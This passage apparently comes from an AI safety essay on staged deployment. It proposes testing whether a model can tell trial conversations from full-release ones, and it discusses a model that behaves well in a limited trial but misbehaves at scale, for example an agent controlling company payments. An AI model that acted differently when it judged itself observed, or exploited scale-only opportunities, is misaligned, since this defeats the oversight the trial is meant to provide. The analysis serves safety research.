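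No published measurement of how well a model can tell a limited trial from full release seems to exist, but a developer could make one after a release. The developer could show the model 1,000 pairs of conversations, each with one from the limited stage and one from full release, and ask which was which. A model that was guessing would get between 47% and 53% right in about 95% of such experiments. A score well above that would show that the conversations differ in ways the model can detect. A score near 50% would be reassuring about single conversations, but much less so about agents that can look things up.

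A model might pass a limited trial and fail at full scale without knowing which stage it is in. In Yudkowsky's comparison, the borrower only has to know that ten dollars aren't worth stealing, not that they are a test. Similarly, an agent that controls a company's payments can see that it controls them whether it has one customer or a million. A developer could therefore give the model its full permissions while it has very few users, so that any temptation those permissions create arises early. The harm to those users could still be serious, and the trial would leave out any opportunity that exists only when thousands of copies are running.
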